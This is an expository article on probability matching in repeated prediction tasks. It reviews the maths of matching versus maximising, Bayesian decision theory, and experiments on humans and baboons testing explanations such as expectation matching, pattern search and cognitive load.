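# Probability matching in human choice and whether Bayesian models of optimal inference can accommodate it

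## The prediction task and the ideal Bayesian chooser

Probability matching is the tendency to choose each option about as often as it turns out to be correct, when chance determines which option is correct. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly with a simple task in which a person predicts which of two lights will come on in each trial. The left light might come on in 70% of trials and the right light in 30%, regardless of earlier trials or anything the person does. Many people end up predicting the left light on roughly 70% of trials, although they would be right more often if they predicted it every time.

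Probability matching matters because many cognitive scientists explain human learning and perception as a close approximation to ideal reasoning with probabilities, and an ideal reasoner predicting the two lights would not match. How serious a problem this is for the theory depends on what ideal reasoning prescribes, and the two-light task is a good case for working that out.

### What matching costs

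Write p for the probability of the likelier light. A matcher predicts that light on a fraction p of trials. Because the draws are independent, a guess carries no information about the draw, so those predictions succeed with probability p. The remaining 1 − p of the guesses go to the other light and succeed with probability 1 − p. The overall success rate is

p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.7, the matcher's expected accuracy is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) uses the same figure to illustrate the problem. Maximising, or choosing the most probable option every time, succeeds on 70% of trials, so the matcher makes twelve fewer correct predictions per hundred trials. Predicting the right number of lefts doesn't help the matcher predict which trials they will occur on. Matching can still feel as if it should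 do better, because the matcher predicts seventy lefts and about seventy occur.

More generally, someone who predicts the likelier light on a fraction q of trials has a success rate of (1 − p) + q(2p − 1), or 0.3 + 0.4q for the 70/30 lights. This rate rises with q, so always predicting the likelier light does best. Overmatching means choosing the likelier option more often than its probability, but not always. Someone who predicts the left light on 85% of trials overmatches and is right 64% of the time.

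The same algebra shows that matching is never much less accurate than maximising. The difference is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is 12 percentage points here, peaks at 12.5 points when p is 0.75, and falls to 8 points when p is 0.9.

In real data, the categories overlap. Saldana and colleagues classified people by their last 60 predictions, allowing for chance variation around each strategy. People who chose the 70% option between about 57% and 81% of the time fitted matching, and those who chose it at least 94% of the time fitted maximising. In the two-option task, the range for pure guessing extended up to about 63%, so someone who chose the 70% option 60% of the time could have been matching or guessing.

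### From evidence to a probability, and from a probability to an answer

The ideal in question comes from Bayesian decision theory, which has one set of rules for revising probabilities and another for making decisions, as Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, lays out. Probabilities here are degrees of belief. The rule for revising them is Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability a reasoner gives to hypothesis H before seeing evidence E. P(E | H), the likelihood, is the probability of that evidence if H is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior, the probability the reasoner should give to H after seeing E.

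Rescorla's worked example is a medical test. A disease affects 2.5% of the population, and the test gives the wrong result for 5% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. John tests positive. The chance of a positive result is 0.95 × 0.025 + 0.05 × 0.975 = 0.0725, so the posterior probability that John is ill is 0.95 × 0.025 / 0.0725, or about 0.33. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 40,000 people, 1,000 are ill, and 950 of them test positive. Another 1,950 of the 39,000 healthy people also test positive, so 950 of the 2,900 people with positive results are ill.

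Bayes' rule has now done all its work, and John still has no idea what to do. For that he needs to know what the possible outcomes are worth to him. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its outcomes, weighting each by its probability. With two possible outcomes C and D,

EU(A) = P(C | A) × U(C) + P(D | A) × U(D)

where U is the value the agent puts on an outcome. The Bayesian rule for decisions is to take the action whose expected utility is highest.

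Suppose a treatment is certain to cure the disease and causes John 1 unit of discomfort, while leaving the disease untreated would cause 10. The expected utility is −1 with treatment and −10 × 0.33, or about −3.3, without it. John should take the treatment, although he is probably healthy. If a friend instead offers him a small prize for correctly guessing whether he is ill, he should guess that he isn't, which has a 67% chance of being right. The posterior is the same in both cases, but the best response differs because the payoffs are different.

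A model of how people revise their beliefs predicts what they will say or do only when combined with a choice rule, which turns a set of probabilities into one response. Eberhardt and Danks, in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences*, stress that psychologists who propose Bayesian models seldom state one. Maximising expected utility is the standard candidate, but other rules can use the same posterior. One is posterior matching, which gives each answer with a frequency equal to its posterior probability. Under this rule, John would guess "ill" with probability 0.33 and "healthy" with probability 0.67, and he would be right about 56% of the time.

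When every correct answer earns the same and every wrong one earns nothing, an answer's expected utility is proportional to its probability of being correct, so maximising expected utility means picking the most probable answer. Experimenters who test Bayesian models usually try to create these conditions by making the hypotheses equally valuable to the participant.

The same reasoning applies to the two lights, even for someone who begins with no idea how often each comes on. Suppose a person initially considers every possible frequency equally likely and then sees the left light on 7 of the first 10 trials. Bayes' rule gives the left light a probability of 8/12, or about 0.67, on the next trial, so the best prediction is "left". The best prediction may change once or twice early on, when the person has seen few trials. Once one light has clearly come on more often, the ideal chooser predicts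 that light on every trial. Guessing the other light occasionally would provide no extra information, because the person sees which light comes on whatever the guess.

Defenders of these rules argue that they are ideal because someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, or who revises them without following Bayes' rule, can be led to accept a series of bets that loses money however things turn out. Rescorla notes that philosophers have criticized this argument on several grounds, including its assumption that exposure to a sure loss is always a sign of irrationality.

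### Why psychologists use an ideal to explain behaviour

The usual justification for explaining what people do by working out what they ought to do draws on the vision scientist David Marr. Marr (1982) argues in *The Philosophy and the Approach* that fully understanding any information-processing device requires three levels of description, which he illustrates with a supermarket cash register.

The computational level describes what problem a device solves and why that is the right problem. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because buying nothing should cost nothing, returning an item should cancel its price, and neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two piles should change the total. Together, these constraints define addition. The algorithmic level describes how the register adds. For example, it might represent prices in Arabic numerals, start with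 the rightmost digits and carry when a column exceeds 9. The implementation level describes what physically carries out the algorithm, such as wires and transistors in the register, or a brain if a child does the same sum by the same method.

Marr thought the three levels constrained each other only loosely. For example, he and Tomaso Poggio replaced their first algorithm for how the brain combines the images from the two eyes without changing the computational theory.

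In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson turned the top level into a procedure called rational analysis, which explains behaviour by showing that it is the best solution to a problem posed by the environment. The steps listed in *Rational Analysis* (Anderson, 2025) are to specify the goal of the cognitive system, model the environment it has adapted to, assume as little as possible about computational limits, derive the optimal behaviour, compare it with the experimental results, and start again if the predictions are wrong.

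In the light-prediction task, the goal is to predict correctly, the environment is a series of independent draws with fixed odds, and the optimum is to predict the left light every time. When this optimum is compared with people's actual choices, the two often differ. The theorist can then start again with a revised account of the goal, the environment or the computational limits, and most attempts to defend matching as rational revise one of these.

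Critics complain that this freedom lets theorists invent environments to fit the data, and Anderson grants that most of these models lack hard evidence that they describe the environments people live in. His theory of memory has better support than most, because he and Lael Schooler checked its assumptions against the rate at which words recur in *New York Times* headlines and found similar statistics. A defence of matching that appeals to some other environment, or to some limit on computation, needs a similar check.

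Bayesian models of cognition grew out of this programme. In many everyday problems, the evidence is consistent with several hypotheses, and Bayes' rule gives the optimal solution. Griffiths (2024), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, therefore places the models at Marr's computational level, which describes an abstract problem and its ideal solution. It seems implausible that people explicitly calculate Bayes' rule whenever they categorise an object or guess at a cause, and the models don't require them to. If a model fits behaviour, any mental process that psychologists propose has to produce results that match the model's.

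According to Eberhardt and Danks, the resulting explanation has two premises: the behaviour is rational or optimal, and some process of learning or evolution leads individuals to behave rationally. With few exceptions, Bayesian models take no position on the mental or neural steps involved. A seemingly irrational choice rule is therefore a bigger problem for them than for a theory about mechanisms, because the first premise is false if the behaviour isn't rational in some sense.

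### Three different things called matching

Vulkan (2000), in *An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching*, observed that researchers disagreed about what "probability matching" means. Some of the confusion is avoidable, because the literature uses "matching" for at least three relations involving choices.

In the two-light task, people match outcome frequencies, which an experimenter can count without any theory of how people think. In posterior matching, the frequencies of people's answers match degrees of belief, which have to come from a model of what the person should believe given the evidence. After hundreds of trials with the lights, the observed frequency and the degree of belief are nearly equal, since a Bayesian's probability for the left light will have settled near 0.7. They differ more when evidence is scarce. After a single trial on which the left light came on, its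 observed frequency is 100%, but a learner who began with all frequencies equally likely gives it a probability of two thirds. John's question about his health concerns one fact, so he has no run of outcomes to match. Griffiths nonetheless uses "probability match" for people whose responses follow their posterior. This usage is common, but it makes it easy to confuse findings about the lights with findings about inference.

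Herrnstein's matching law is further away. In an experiment that Richard Herrnstein published in 1961, and that Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, describes, a hungry pigeon could peck at two keys. Each key had its own timer. After a varying interval food became available, and the next peck on that key delivered it. The pigeons' behaviour followed the relation

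B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are the rates of pecking on the two keys and R₁ and R₂ are the rates of reward the bird actually received from them. Put differently, each peck paid equally well on either key.

The timers make this a different problem from the lights, because food that has become available waits for the bird. The longer the bird leaves a key alone, the more likely that key is to have food, so it makes sense to visit the poorer key occasionally. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* describes Herrnstein's law as optimal or nearly optimal under such conditions. Prelec imagines a case where it isn't. Option A gives a reward with probability 0.03 whenever it is chosen, while option B has a reward that becomes available with probability 0.02 on each trial and then waits. The best policy is to choose A twelve times and then B once, which yields 4.55 rewards per hundred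 trials. Following Herrnstein's law yields 3.00, the same as choosing A every time.

Applied to the two lights, the law has a surprising consequence. A probability matcher who makes a hundred predictions scores about 49 times on the left light and 9 times on the right. The left light gets 70% of the choices and supplies 84% of the rewards, so the matcher breaks Herrnstein's law. The maximiser puts all choices on the left light, receives all rewards from it, and satisfies the law exactly. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, warn against confusing the two for this reason. (Someone who stubbornly predicted the right light every time would satisfy the equation as well, so with fixed odds it is not much of a guide to good choices.)

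The meaning of "overmatching" also depends on the standard used. Researchers who work with Herrnstein's law use it for a preference stronger than the law predicts, as in the rat experiments of *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, and "undermatching" for a weaker one. A person who predicts the left light on 85% of trials overmatches relative to its 70% frequency, but undermatches by Herrnstein's law because about 93% of the person's rewards come from the left light.

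*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), a central paper in the attempt to reconcile matching with Bayesian inference, conflates all three kinds of matching in one sentence. It cites Herrnstein's 1961 paper as the source for "probability matching", which it offers as a way to link a Bayesian posterior to people's responses. Its argument doesn't depend on the citation, but Herrnstein's experiment is not evidence that anyone matches a posterior or the odds of two lights. His pigeons divided their pecks in proportion to the food they received, on schedules that rewarded them for going back and forth.

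## How often people match when they predict again and again

According to *Effect of First-Order Conditional Probability in a Two-Choice Learning Situation* (Anderson, 1960), Grant, Hake and Hornseth first reported the finding about the two lights in 1951. (This is Norman Anderson, not the John Anderson who proposed rational analysis.) Their report came ten years before Herrnstein's pigeon experiment. *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) cites the 1951 report and Jacqueline Goodnow's 1955 experiments as early demonstrations of matching.

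### A theory that predicted matching

Anderson's experiments illustrate the procedure. Psychology students sat in booths nine feet from a black panel with two lamps on it. When a tone sounded, they pressed one of two keys, and about a second after the tone stopped, one of the lamps lit for 0.8 seconds. At the fastest rate a trial took five seconds, so 300 trials took 25 minutes. The students received class points for taking part. As Saldana and colleagues point out, experiments with human adults have typically offered no reward for a correct prediction beyond the satisfaction of being right.

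Psychologists had a particular reason to care about the result, because a mathematical theory of learning predicted it. William Estes and J. H. Straughan published the version for fixed odds in 1954, and Estes (1957), in *Theory of Learning with Constant, Variable, or Contingent Probabilities of Reinforcement*, extended it. Write qₙ for the probability that a person predicts the left light on trial n, and θ for a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the left light then comes on,

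qₙ₊₁ = (1 − θ)qₙ + θ

and if the right light comes on,

qₙ₊₁ = (1 − θ)qₙ

Each left light moves the person a fixed fraction of the way towards always predicting left, and each right light moves the person the same fraction of the way towards never predicting it. The person's own guess makes no difference. If the left light comes on with probability p, the average over many people is

qₙ = p − (p − q₁)(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹

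The last term shrinks towards zero, so qₙ approaches p. With p = 0.7, a starting point of 0.5 and θ = 0.05, the learning rate in Estes's illustrative curves, the average reaches 0.63 by trial 21 and 0.69 by trial 61, then levels off at 0.70. It goes no higher because the model has no term for the value of a correct prediction.

Estes also showed that the proportions of predictions and outcomes converge in the long run even if the odds change from trial to trial, as long as the predictions don't affect the lights. He called this a "matching law" four years before Herrnstein published the unrelated result now known by that name.

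People didn't always choose as the theory predicted. In Anderson's second experiment, the two lights came on equally often overall, but he varied how often the same light came on twice in a row, so students were in effect predicting a repeat or a switch. Students who saw mostly repeats overmatched. Over trials 201 to 300, those who saw repeats 70% of the time predicted a repeat on 84% of trials, and those who saw repeats 80% of the time predicted one on 90%. Students who saw switches 70% of the time predicted a switch on only 65% of trials, slightly less than matching. When repeats and switches were equally likely, students still predicted a repeat 62% of the time. Anderson could fit a revised version of Estes's theory to the groups that saw mostly repeats, but not to those that saw mostly switches.

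### Why economists took notice

Economists can often explain an odd choice by attributing unusual tastes to the person who made it. Someone who turns down a favourable bet, for example, may just dislike risk. Tastes can't explain matching in this way, because matching violates the principle of stochastic dominance, which Koehler and James call a cornerstone of rational choice theory. The principle says that a gamble with a higher chance of a prize is better than an otherwise identical gamble with a lower chance. Suppose each correct prediction pays a dollar. Predicting the less frequent light gives a 30% chance of a dollar and predicting the other gives a 70% chance, so predicting the less frequent light is the worse choice whatever a person's attitude to risk.

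The total number of correct predictions is just as uncertain for someone who plans seventy lefts and thirty rights as for someone who plans a hundred lefts, because a prediction that succeeds with probability 0.7 has the same variance as one that succeeds with probability 0.3 (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). Dividing predictions between the lights therefore doesn't reduce risk the way dividing savings between investments does.

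Many people diversify their guesses even when one option is always the most likely. The economist Rubinstein (2002) asked students to guess the colours of five cards in sealed envelopes and to imagine a prize for each correct guess. Green was the most likely colour for every card, but only 42% of one class of 50 and 38% of another class of 74 guessed green five times. About 30% of the students roughly matched the proportions of the colours, guessing green twice and each of the other three colours once.

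Vulkan wrote his review for economists because other researchers were citing matching as evidence for adaptive learning models, in which past outcomes gradually change people's choices, and against the idea that people maximise expected utility. Interest in such models was growing as economists tried to explain equilibrium as the result of learning. Predicting which of two lights will come on, when the odds are fixed, is among the easiest learning problems. If people can't find the best option there, it is hard to assume that they will find it in a market or a game, where everyone else is learning too.

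Vulkan noted that scholars disagreed about whether the data were valid. He responded with a comprehensive survey of experiments on repeated choices between two options and compared the predictions of rival theories. If the early results arose because students were bored and had nothing to gain, they might be a poor guide to how people behave when mistakes have consequences.

### Money, feedback and practice

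Some economists and psychologists think that people match much less when they are paid for correct guesses. Vecon Lab's *Probability Matching Experiment* (2025), a program that runs the task for teaching and research, includes a note that describes matching as "clearly irrational" and reports that some researchers have found it to be rare when correct guesses earn money. The note refers readers to Sidney Siegel's work in the late 1950s.

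In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002) ran three experiments designed to give people the best possible chance of maximising, with large payments, regular and meaningful feedback, and extensive training. A large proportion of participants in each experiment adopted the optimal strategy, and all three aids contributed. Shanks and colleagues took this as support for rational choice theory.

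This is good evidence that many people can learn to maximise, which Estes's original model doesn't allow. It is weaker evidence that they choose as the theory says they should. An expected-utility maximiser who finds the task effortless will prefer a 70% chance of a penny to a 30% chance, so the size of the payment shouldn't matter. It also doesn't take long to work out which light is likelier. With 70/30 odds, there is a more than 99% chance that the likelier light will have come on more often after 50 trials. If people need much more practice than that, they must be learning something other than which light to bet on.

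People do seem to need more trials. *Some Considerations in Probability Learning*, a report from the Educational Testing Service, describes people who believed the sequence had a pattern they could work out. They matched early in the experiment, as Estes predicted, but after about a thousand trials they were choosing the likelier option almost all the time. People who clearly understood the sequence was random maximised very quickly. At Anderson's five seconds per trial, a thousand trials would take well over an hour. Researchers who stopped after 300 could easily mistake matching for the end point of learning.

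Still, neither money nor education reliably produces maximising. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, found that people, including those trained in probability, continued to divide their choices when paid real money. In *Is probability matching smart?* (2003), West and Stanovich gave two kinds of probabilistic choice task to 1,557 university students, the largest of these samples, across three experiments. Choosing the most probable alternative was not the majority response. The results of Shanks and colleagues are therefore best read as showing what people can do under favourable conditions, rather than how often they maximise in general.

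### How an average can invent a matcher

The early evidence has a more basic problem. Estes's model in principle gives a probability for each person on each trial, but Estes and Suppes acknowledge in *Foundations of Linear Models* that evaluating these for individuals was impractical. Tests of the model therefore usually relied on averages across people, and an average of 70% doesn't imply that anyone chose the left light 70% of the time.

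Suppose twenty people each make 60 predictions. Eight of them have learned to maximise, so they predict the left light every time, making 480 left predictions between them. The other twelve guess at random and predict it about 30 times each, which adds about 360. Together, the group predicts the left light about 840 times out of 1,200, or about 70% of the time, although nobody in it is matching.

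Average accuracy doesn't distinguish this mixture from a group of matchers either. The maximisers are right 70% of the time and the guessers 50%, so the group as a whole is right 58% of the time, the same as for matchers. Expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of left predictions, so any two groups with the same average share have the same average accuracy.

One might hope that the learning curve would help, since Estes's model describes gradual improvement. Suppose instead that everyone starts by guessing at random. Six in ten people never stop, while each of the others has a 5% chance after every trial of switching permanently to the left light. The average share of left predictions on trial n is then

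0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ⁻¹) = 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

which is precisely the curve that Estes's model produced above with θ = 0.05. In this group nobody learns gradually and nobody ends up matching, but the average follows the equation perfectly.

The difference shows up in how much people vary. If twenty people each predict left with probability 0.7, chance alone gives their individual shares over 60 trials a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. In the mixture of maximisers and guessers, it is about 25 points, with one cluster at 100% and another around 50%. Even so, a random guesser has about a 12% chance of choosing left often enough over 60 trials to fall within the range that Saldana and colleagues accept as matching. Among twelve guessers, one or two would probably look like matchers.

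### Individual people, and baboons

Saldana and colleagues looked at individuals. They recruited 238 American adults online for three experiments in which people chose between coloured shapes. In the first, each correct choice earned two cents and people made 240 choices. Some had two shapes to choose from, with 70/30 odds, and some had three, with odds of 70/15/15. (Other participants had shapes with equal odds, which leaves nothing to maximise.)

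With two shapes, five of the 20 people were maximising in the last 60 trials. Six were overmatching, and the other nine were in the ranges for matching and guessing, which overlap. By the middle of the experiment, people were choosing the better shape more than 70% of the time on average, so the group was overmatching. With three shapes, 12 of 20 people were maximising and only one was matching.

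Saldana and colleagues then doubled the number of trials to 480 and tested 39 new people on each version. In the last 60 trials they divided as follows:

| Strategy | Two shapes | Three shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising | 13 | 26 |
| Overmatching | 8 | 6 |
| Matching | 11 | 2 |
| Random guessing | 6 | 5 |
| Matching or guessing (ambiguous) | 1 | 0 |

Like the imaginary mixture, the group with two shapes contains both maximisers and guessers, but it also has a fair number of people whose choices fit matching. The extra trials made little difference. An exploratory analysis of the second half of the experiment showed no clear further rise in the share of optimal choices.

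The stakes were low. Over 480 trials a maximiser could expect a bonus of $6.72 and a matcher with two shapes about $5.57, a difference of roughly $1.15. Matching costs more with three shapes, because a matcher's accuracy drops to 53.5%, but a third experiment suggests that this isn't why people maximised more with three shapes. In that experiment, people who chose wrongly saw the correct shape, selected it and received the bonus anyway, so every strategy earned the same amount. People still maximised more with three shapes than with two. This counts against small differences in pay as the cause, though we can't infer from it what effect the larger payments used by Shanks and colleagues would have.

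The same team gave the task to 20 Guinea baboons at a research centre in France. The animals could enter booths with touch screens whenever they liked, and correct choices earned pellets of wheat. In the first 240 trials their choices looked roughly like matching. By the second 240 they had switched to maximising, and all of them were maximising at the end of 2,400 trials, whether they had two shapes or three. When a wrong choice no longer meant losing the pellet, only two of the 13 baboons who completed this version maximised. Most of the others began touching the same place on the screen whatever shape appeared there.

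Earlier research had suggested that adult humans were unusual. Saldana and colleagues cite studies in which monkeys and rats tended to maximise, while pigeons, fish and cockroaches matched. Young children also seem to match less than adults do. But the comparisons with animals are weak, because animals almost always work for rewards and get far more trials than humans. The baboon experiment is more informative because humans and baboons did very similar tasks and can be compared over the same 480 trials.

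Saldana and colleagues conclude that matching is not the default strategy in humans or other primates. The evidence is strong for the baboons and for the version with three shapes. For people choosing between two shapes, it shows only that there was no obvious default, since 11 of 39 people fitted matching and 13 maximised. The instructions may also have affected these results. Saldana and colleagues deliberately told people to think about each trial separately, which earlier studies had found increases maximising. Instructions that draw attention to the whole sequence would probably have produced more matching.

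Some of the 11 may not really have been matching, because the accepted range is wide enough for someone to land in it without aiming for 70%. Koehler and James have sharper evidence from a different task. They showed people ten pairs of upside-down cups, each with one green and one red cup, and explained that a dollar coin was under one cup in each pair, chosen by rolling a ten-sided die with seven green faces and three red ones. People marked one cup in each pair and kept the coins they found. The two most common responses were to choose green all ten times and to choose it exactly seven times. More people maximised than matched in that study, but Koehler and James found the reverse in others. The people who chose green seven times individually matched, whatever the group average was, even though they knew the odds before they started.

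## Why people match in the prediction task

Psychologists have proposed four main causes of matching: misusing a sensible expectation about the whole series, searching for patterns, having limited effort and memory, and learning from outcomes in a way that never settles on one option. Uncertainty about which colour was likelier can't explain why people matched in the cups experiment.

### Spreading guesses to fit an expectation

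Koehler and James call the first explanation expectation matching. Suppose someone has to guess the results of ten rolls of a die with seven green faces and three red ones. Most people immediately expect about seven greens and three reds. Seven is a good estimate of how many greens will come up, but people also use it to answer the harder question of how many times to guess green. Psychologists call this attribute substitution. Someone who thinks for longer may realise that guessing green every time would win more, but many don't think for longer, or do and still miss it.

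If this is right, people should match less when something discourages them from thinking about the series as a whole. James and Koehler (2011), in *Banking on a Bad Bet*, tested this in three experiments. In the first, some people guessed the outcomes of ten different games, such as spinning a wheel of fortune, rolling a die and drawing a ping-pong ball from a bingo cage, while others played one of these games ten times. Every game had two outcomes, with chances of 70% and 30%, and the players knew this in advance. According to Koehler and James, 38% of the people who repeated one game matched exactly and 44% maximised. Of those who played ten different games, only 3% matched and 70% maximised.

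The second experiment found a similar result when comparing ten rolls of one die with single rolls of ten dice that had different symbols. In the third, everyone guessed the same ten rolls. Beforehand, some people said how many times they expected each outcome, while others said which outcome was more likely on any single roll. The first group matched more and maximised less. This last result is the least convincing, because saying "seven and three" just before guessing may prompt people to think of those numbers.

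Expectation matching also implies that many matchers would prefer to maximise if they thought of it. In the cups experiment, Koehler and James described both strategies to people who had made their guesses but hadn't yet seen where the coins were. More than 40% of those who had matched said maximising would earn more. When other people compared the strategies before playing, more of them maximised.

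Encouraging people to think harder has a similar effect. Kogler and Kühberger used two versions of Rubinstein's game with five cards in envelopes. One compared the game to a lottery, and the other presented it as a test of statistical competence and advised people to reconsider their first answers. Koehler and James report that 15% of people maximised in the lottery version and 43% in the test version, while matching fell from 61% to 37%. People who are good at resisting tempting wrong answers also maximise more. In the cups experiment, the number of guesses for the likelier colour correlated at 0.40 with scores on the cognitive reflection test, three short sums that each have an obvious but incorrect answer.

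### A hint works early and feedback works late

Newell, Koehler and colleagues (2012), in *Probability matching in risky choice*, combined a hint with feedback and found that failing to think of the better strategy only partly explains matching. In their second experiment, 100 Australian students guessed 300 rolls of a simulated die with seven faces of one colour and three of another, for two cents per correct guess. Half the students first read descriptions of matching and maximising and said which would win more money. In both the hint and no-hint groups, half the students saw the result of every roll and the rest saw none.

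In the first 50 rolls, students given the hint guessed the likelier colour 83% of the time, compared with 77% for the others, and feedback made no significant difference. In the last 50 rolls, the hint no longer had a significant effect, but students with feedback guessed the likelier colour 87% of the time, compared with 78% for those without it.

The effect of feedback is strange, because the students already knew the odds and the results gave them no new information. Feedback even helped the students who had recognised from the start that maximising was better. Expectation matching explains why students began near 70%, and the effect of the hint makes sense if maximising hadn't occurred to them. But expectation matching doesn't explain why seeing a few hundred uninformative results gradually led them to guess the more likely colour more often. Simple learning from reward might, since a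 guess that is rewarded more often becomes more attractive.

Newell and colleagues also consider whether people misunderstand the task. Someone who thought the task was to produce a realistic series of rolls would be right to include three reds. Newell and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because they paid students for each correct guess and reminded them of this after every ten rolls. Many people also choose matching when researchers simply describe the problem and ask for the best strategy.

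### People who see both strategies and still match

The newest of these studies, *Probability matching and statistical naïveté* (Barlow, Doan and colleagues, 2025), casts doubt on the idea that most matchers would recognise maximising as better if someone pointed it out. In three experiments, 907 American adults imagined a player searching for quarters under ten pairs of cups, with seven-to-three odds in favour of the green cup, and said which cups the player should choose. They also estimated how many quarters people would find on average by matching, maximising or splitting their guesses evenly.

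In the first experiment, people who recommended something close to matching expected it to win 5.9 quarters and expected maximising to win 6.0. The correct averages are 5.8 and 7. So the matchers judged their own strategy quite accurately but saw almost no advantage in maximising. Only 31% of them ranked all three strategies correctly, compared with 76% of those who recommended maximising.

Barlow and colleagues argue that earlier researchers may have overestimated how many people understand the advantage of maximising. Asking someone which strategy would win more money implies that one of them would. The finding that 40% of matchers later prefer maximising is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it appears, because some may have been guessing between two options.

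In the third experiment, some people estimated the payouts before recommending any cups. They matched less than people who chose first, but matching was still their most common response. Most of the initial matchers who ranked the payouts correctly then recommended matching again. The quarters were imaginary, so people lost nothing by ignoring their own estimates. Still, for many people, failing to think of maximising can't be the only reason they match.

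From the first experiment to the second, the share of people recommending something close to matching rose from 43% to 62%, while the share recommending something close to maximising fell from 45% to 19%. The main change in design was that people typed the total number of green and purple choices instead of clicking a cup in each pair. Barlow and colleagues suspect that some unmotivated people in the first experiment clicked straight down one column and so looked like maximisers. Expectation matching could also explain the shift, since typing totals encourages people to think about all ten choices together. The two experiments had separate groups of participants, so the comparison can't settle which explanation is right.

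### Looking for a pattern

Some people may match because they don't believe the series is random. As Saldana and colleagues point out, sequences of independent random outcomes are rare in ordinary life. Someone who suspects a hidden rule has a reason to aim higher than 70% correct.

People can learn fairly complicated rules. One example that Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, discuss is a series that repeats these twelve outcomes:

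001010001100

The outcome 0 occurs eight times and 1 occurs four times, so someone who always predicts 0 is right two-thirds of the time. Someone who remembers the last five outcomes can predict the next one perfectly, and so will predict each outcome as often as it occurs. A person trying out imaginary patterns on a random series would also match, as long as those patterns contained the outcomes in the same proportions as the series.

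If matchers are looking for patterns, they should be better than maximisers at finding a real one. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, tested this with a prediction task in two halves. They identified matchers and maximisers from people's choices in the first half, which was random. The second half contained a pattern, which matchers were more likely to detect. This suggests that whatever made matchers do worse in the random half helped when there was a pattern to find.

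This doesn't prove that looking for patterns causes matching. People chose how to play the first half, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, maximisers may have stopped paying attention. Koehler and James also question whether people need to match in order to search, since a person could predict the likelier colour every time and still look for a pattern in the results, which are visible whatever the guess. They suggest that matching might instead lead people to look for patterns, because someone who has decided to guess seven greens and three reds still needs to work out where the reds should go.

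Some experimental evidence suggests that how random a series looks affects whether people match. George Wolford and colleagues altered a series so that the outcomes alternated more often. This made it less random but closer to what people think randomness looks like, and people maximised more. Koehler and James regard this as the strongest evidence for pattern search, because Wolford's team changed the series instead of comparing people who had chosen different strategies. Koehler and James add that people might have abandoned a hopeless search sooner and then reconsidered their plan to match.

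A more direct test is to make patterns impossible to see or use. Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, did this with 120 students and a bag of marbles. Half the students watched 40 random draws one at a time, while the other half learned only the totals, 30 green and 10 red. The students then bet on 20 more draws at 50 cents per correct guess. Within each half, some guessed one draw at a time and others said only how many times they would guess each colour. Students who both saw and gave only totals could not look for a pattern or use one.

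To allow for students who misjudged the odds, the researchers measured each student's choices with an index:

(C − E) / (1 − E)

C is the share of guesses for green, and E is the student's own estimate of the share of green marbles. The index is 0 for exact matching and 1 for maximising. A student who thinks 70% of the marbles are green and guesses green 85% of the time scores 0.5.

Of the students in the final analysis, 46 scored exactly 0 and 14 scored exactly 1. The average score was 0.12 and didn't differ significantly depending on whether students could see or use patterns. Koehler and James then repeated the experiment with 123 psychology students and imaginary payments. Again, 46 students matched exactly, and 24 of them were in the group that received and gave only totals. This is the opposite of what one would expect if matching depended on looking for patterns.

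People match less across ten different games than in one repeated game, but this drop could support either pattern search or expectation matching, because ten unrelated games offer no pattern to look for. With the marbles, there was no pattern to find, but people could easily think about the whole series, and they still matched. This favours expectation matching, at least when people know the odds. Pattern search may still add to matching when people watch hundreds of outcomes and have to work out the odds themselves.

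### Is matching easy or hard?

A lack of energy or ability to do something better may explain some matching, but not necessarily all of it. Gaissmaier and Schooler found that some matchers seemed to use a shortcut called "win-stay, lose-shift", which means repeating a guess that was right and switching after one that was wrong. In one experiment, the people who used it had low working memory capacity, meaning they could hold relatively little information in mind at once.

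With two lights, the shortcut amounts to predicting whichever light came on last. If the left light comes on in 70% of trials, it was also the last light to come on before about 70% of guesses, so the person matches without estimating any probabilities or remembering more than one trial. (Drawing a single mental sample from one's beliefs would lead to the same proportions by a different route.)

Matching can also take more effort than maximising. A maximiser presses the same key every time, while someone aiming for seven lefts in ten has to keep some track of earlier guesses. Koehler and James therefore distinguish between thinking of a strategy and carrying it out. Matching may be easier to think of but harder to carry out.

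The effect of a distracting second task on matching is hard to predict. The distraction should increase matching if people need to think carefully to discover maximising, but reduce it if they match because they are trying to remember and test patterns.

Wolford and colleagues reported in 2004 that people who had to remember the last three numbers on the screen while predicting matched less and maximised more than people who only made predictions. Comparing shapes instead had little effect. Wolford and colleagues concluded that remembering numbers used up the mental resources people needed to search for patterns. Other researchers often cited this result, although each group had only ten people.

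Schulze, James and colleagues (2019), in *Probability matching does not decrease under cognitive load*, repeated the experiment with 162 students in Australia and Canada. They published their methods and planned analysis beforehand, which was particularly useful because two of them, James and Koehler, had argued for a rival explanation. Students made 500 predictions about where a square would appear, with 75/25 odds and one cent for each correct answer. Some also had to remember the last three digits they had seen and report them four times in every hundred trials.

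The distraction made no significant difference. In the last hundred trials, students who had to remember digits chose the likelier option slightly less often than students who only made predictions, by 0.11 standard deviations. Wolford and colleagues had found a difference of about 1.09 standard deviations in the opposite direction. The 95% confidence interval in the new experiment ran from 0.48 standard deviations less to 0.27 more, so it excluded anything close to the original effect. The results were about four times as probable if the distraction had no effect as if it had one.

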